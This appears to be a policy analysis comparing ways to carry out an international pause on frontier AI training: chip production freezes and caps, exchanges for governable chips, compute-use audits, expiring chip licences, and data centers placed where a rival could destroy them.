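| Freeze for two years, then exchange old chips for governable ones | 20 | 53 | 53 |
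| Cap ordinary chips at 5 million a year, with no limit on governable ones | 61 | 89 | 89 |
| Allow ordinary chips, with 70 percent of computing power reserved for customers | 145 | 145 | 102 |
| Allow ordinary chips, with new ones abroad and 10 million old ones in storage | 145 | 145 | 135 |

Even a full freeze on chip production would leave customers with more computing power than they had before the halt. If every company divided its chips as OpenAI did in 2025, customers were getting about 26 million of the 53 million H100-equivalents when the halt began. Under the freeze they would have 46 million, almost twice as much.

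### A freeze until governable chips are ready

Nobody seems to have proposed this sequence as a complete plan, but it follows from the numbers on chip replacement. The closest published rule is in MIRI's draft treaty, which would stop production wherever inspectors can't track the chips and let it resume when they can.

Factories would make no AI chips for two years, then only governable ones. In the third year they would add 33 million H100-equivalents without adding any unverified computing power, assuming they returned to full output at once. If the first new chips took six months to arrive, the total after three years would be about 62 million instead of 79 million.

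The greater risk is that governable chips won't be ready in time. MIRI's researchers thought development might take as long as five years, and by then the whole starting stock would have worn out. Governments wouldn't let businesses and hospitals run out of chips, so they would probably allow ordinary production again or accept a weak verification feature. They could agree in advance on a date when factories would start making replacement chips for monitored sites, whether or not a governable design was ready.

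Governments would also have to agree on when a chip design is ready. Chipmakers would lose sales every month and press officials to approve a design before engineers had tried hard enough to break it. If both governments had to approve the design, either one could keep the other's factories closed by refusing. The freeze would also need an exception for test batches, because engineers can't finish a new chip without making some.

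### Exchanging old chips for new ones

Under an exchange, a data center could install a governable chip only after handing over old chips with the same computing power for inspectors to destroy. No known proposal takes exactly this form. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday propose something close, retiring old chips as inference-only ones arrive, and Krueger would have governments buy chips back.

The exchange removes unverified computing power faster than any other arrangement in the table. After three years, 20 million unverified H100-equivalents would remain, and the last would be gone about seven months later. But people would have 53 million H100-equivalents for permitted work, compared with 79 million if owners could keep their old chips.

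It would also be expensive. Of the 33 million H100-equivalents handed over in the third year, about 7 million would be worn out anyway, but the other 26 million would still work. Those 26 million would have cost about $780 billion new at the mid-2025 price of an H100. Chips sold later cost less per unit of computing power, and used chips are worth less than new ones, but governments would still have to pay the owners a very large sum or face resistance from them.

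The result depends on whether officials count chips or computing power. If they exchanged chips one for one, and each new chip had the power of two and a half old ones, the new chips made in the third year would displace only 13 million H100-equivalents, leaving 40 million unverified and a total of 73 million. Counting in H100-equivalents would fix most of this problem. But two chips with the same H100-equivalent rating can differ in their memory and in the speed of their links to other chips, which matter a great deal for training, so officials would need limits on those too.

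Owners would not hand in chips they were hiding. They might also hand in broken chips and keep good ones, so inspectors would have to check each chip against a register.

The exchange would also be lopsided between the two main countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries had to give up equal amounts, China would run out of old chips when the United States had given up only a ninth of its own. A proportional exchange would be fairer, but it would preserve the American lead. China would need a source of new chips in either case. If it holds about a tenth of the starting stock, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, its own factories would take eight years to replace those chips at the 2026 rate, which is longer than the old chips would last.

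### Caps on output

MIRI's draft would let the two governments limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Plan A would limit how quickly companies can deploy new computing power and robots. Buteau writes in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments would auction permits for this capacity and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend.

Plan A also includes an approach to phones and laptops that could work for AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that linking small chips together is a very inefficient way to train a model. The largest training run spread over many locations so far used AI chips and still reached only about 0.1 percent of the scale of a frontier model. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could arrange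 in secret.

If the world had twice as many devices, 2.5 to 5 percent of them would be enough. So Plan A suggests that governments act if production of consumer hardware looks likely to reach about twice its current level, which at current growth rates would happen in the mid-2030s. One option is cap and trade, in which officials issue a fixed number of permits that manufacturers buy and sell. Only ordinary chips would need permits, and manufacturers could make unlimited numbers of a redesigned chip that can't train AI. Nobody would need a licence to own a laptop, but the permits would make some laptops more expensive until manufacturers switched to the redesigned chips.

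Plan A doesn't apply this to data centers, but governments could. Suppose they allowed 5 million H100-equivalents of ordinary AI chips a year and any number of governable ones. As under a complete freeze, chipmakers would have a strong commercial reason to finish a governable design quickly, but they would have some income in the meantime. Compared with a freeze, there would be 10 million more H100-equivalents of unverified computing power by the end of the second year and 15 million more by the end of the third.

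If governments set no limit on the production of chips redesigned to prevent training, the halt would depend on the redesign working. If engineers found a way to train on these chips, the whole stock would become available for training. This would be a worse problem with consumer devices than with data centers, because officials couldn't recall billions of phones.

A cap on the number of chips would also limit computing power less as chips improved. Plan S, the long shutdown in the AI Futures Project's scenario, lets chip factories keep growing slowly under heavy regulation. One reader called this a mistake because cheaper and more efficient chips would still make AI development much faster when the shutdown ended. Officials could account for chip improvements by setting the cap in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power.

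One of Plan A's authors doubts that simple limits on computing power are enough. This author gives a well-run Plan A a 95 percent chance of leading to a great future. A ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh limits on computing power, with no exemption for safety research, gets 50 percent, and no slowdown gets 20 percent. These are guesses by someone who helped write Plan A, but even this author expects a crude cap to do much better than no slowdown.

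### Reserving new chips for inference

Governments could also let the stock of chips grow and control what companies do with it. Besides its stopgap of using every chip for inference, the AI Futures Project has proposed a looser rule for American companies that would reserve at least 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with a few exceptions, so a company that used its safety research chips to improve its models would also help its competitors.

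The Institute for Progress's version of pacing would also move computing power out of risky research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, its researchers Fist, Khan and colleagues say any intervention should avoid slowing the spread of existing AI and ideally speed it up, which new inference chips would do. They aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

If chip production continues, a limit set as a percentage of the stock rises as the stock grows. In the example, 5 percent of the stock is 2.7 million H100-equivalents at the start and 7.3 million after three years of ordinary production, so companies could use almost three times as much computing power to improve their models without breaking the rule. Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15 percent on this kind of research, starting in January 2027. That would allow about 8 million H100-equivalents at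 first and 22 million after three years, which is not far below the 27 million that companies probably used for all research and training before the halt. Governments could avoid this growth by setting the allowance as a fixed amount of computing power.

Larsen and Dean estimate that their cap would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, which they call most likely insufficient. They want governments to use that year to put something more durable in place, such as Plan A or Plan S.

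Companies could also use inference to prepare for training. A company could run its model for an outside firm that produced training data and sold it back, and the work would count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Companies might still stockpile AI-generated data before the rule took effect, and their engineers would keep finding ways to get more answers from the same chips.

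Someone would have to check how companies used their chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs such a check, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. In the version Larsen and Dean describe, a company would log each job's chip type, hours used and the person or account responsible. It would publish a breakdown about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify it.

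Larsen and Dean think their basic method is not robust enough for a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If that means 6 percent of all computing power, the error would be 8.7 million H100-equivalents after three years of ordinary production. That is 87 times the 100,000 that a government might set as the limit for a secret project. Such audits could slow companies considerably, but they couldn't assure one government that another was respecting a halt.

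Rival governments would need closer monitoring. A working paper published by MIRI, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, describes equipment that would record evidence of each forward pass (one run of data through a model) and trace it to a particular chip and time. Inspectors could use the evidence to tell inference from training, or to confirm that a site ran only approved models. Several kinds of trusted computers would repeat some of the calculations, so that a flaw in one kind wouldn't hide a violation.

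The AI Futures Project thinks that if governments hadn't prepared such checks, each country might have to temporarily shut down the large majority of its GPUs. If they shut down four-fifths of the starting stock, people would have about 11 million H100-equivalents, less than half of what they had before the halt. Plan A would avoid this by retrofitting installed chips so that they could only run inference.

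### Licences that lapse when a country withdraws

Under Plan A, each government would license the other's chips. If the cryptographic software for this weren't ready in time, governments would use cruder kill switches at first, according to Astral Codex Ten. Under a related arrangement, licences would expire unless both governments kept renewing them. If either withdrew, every governable chip would stop working, including that government's own.

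The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes a way for several countries to control chips jointly through FlexHEG, the secure module that would sit beside each one. The countries would set and update the rules through a cryptographic process, so that a module would accept only restrictions they had all agreed on. Governments could write the lapse into those rules.

Suppose the agreement collapsed at the end of the third year. If governments had frozen production and then allowed only governable chips, 33 million H100-equivalents would stop working and 46 million ordinary ones would remain. If they had required owners to exchange old chips for governable ones, only 20 million ordinary ones would remain. The licences therefore do much more to prevent a race when governments have also removed the old chips.

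If all ordinary chips were exchanged and the agreement then lapsed, every legal AI chip in the world would stop working, and a government that had hidden 100,000 ordinary chips would have the largest working stock. It could gain a decisive advantage by withdrawing. Countries would therefore need to keep some ordinary chips in an agreed reserve, which inspectors would guard while the agreement lasted.

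A country could also use withdrawal to harm a rival. If the American economy relied on nine times as much AI computing power as China's, a lapse in licences would probably disrupt the United States more. Longer licences would give hospitals and banks time to move important work to other computers. But a country could keep training until its licences expired, and three months might be long enough for a dangerous run. Governments could give longer licences to chips in essential services and put those chips in small groups with slow links, so that they would be of little use for training.

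### Data centers that a rival can destroy

Under Plan A, the United States and China would keep adding computing power and prepare to destroy it if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction. After the deal, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, which borders China, and China would build its own in Canada, which borders the United States.

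Neither country could defend data centers so close to its rival. If the agreement broke down, each would wreck its own equipment as it left, so that the other couldn't seize working chips. The aim is for both sides to lose their new computing power without any bombing. One author argues that more distant sites would be more dangerous, because the two countries might fight over them, one might seize the other's chips and keep them, or both might decide that destroying the chips wasn't worth the trouble.

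Each country would also keep a small, agreed reserve in "cold storage", divided to reflect the balance of computing power before the deal. At Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, a reserve of 10 million H100-equivalents would give the United States 9 million and China 1 million. The reserve could also hold models trained by safer but less efficient methods, and chips that can run only one model because its parameters are permanently built into them.

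In the example, factories make 99 million H100-equivalents in three years, and companies install them all abroad. People could then use 135 million. If the agreement collapsed and both countries destroyed their foreign sites, 46 million would be left. This is the same number as a freeze would leave, but people would have had almost three times as much computing power in the meantime as under a freeze. Only 10 million of the 46 million would be in the agreed reserve. The other 36 million would be old chips still running at home, mostly in the United States. The two governments would have to move or destroy these too, or wait two more years for them to wear out.

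Electricity is a practical problem. A reader of the scenario, relying on a chatbot's answer, put the capacity of Mongolia's power grid at about 2 gigawatts. If the United States installed 72 percent of the new chips there, its recent share, they would draw about 80 gigawatts if they used power at the same rate as OpenAI's data centers in late 2025. Even if the new chips used half as much power, companies would have to build about twenty times Mongolia's present capacity. The same reader thought Canada, which has a far larger grid, could host China's data centers.

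Mongolia and Canada would also have to agree. Friedman objects that Plan A treats them as strategically convenient, while countries outside the deal have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty, security guarantees and access to technology. Mongolia would accept sites meant to be destroyed in a crisis. Canada, an American ally, would host the most valuable computers of the United States' main rival.

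A further difficulty is that a government would have to decide to destroy the data centers. If China secretly resumed training and the United States found out, American companies would want to keep using their chips in Mongolia to catch up, and China might hesitate to attack them for fear of losing its own in Canada. If neither side acted, both would race with all the computing power that the agreement had allowed them to build. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for creating a stalemate between the two countries without real procedures for making decisions. A government that discovered a minor violation would need a milder response than destroying its rival's data centers.

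The scheme makes more sense for Plan A, which needs the extra computing power for training, than for a training halt. During a halt, foreign sites would mainly give people more inference. Governments could provide some of that inference without foreign sites by allowing only governable chips once a good design was ready.
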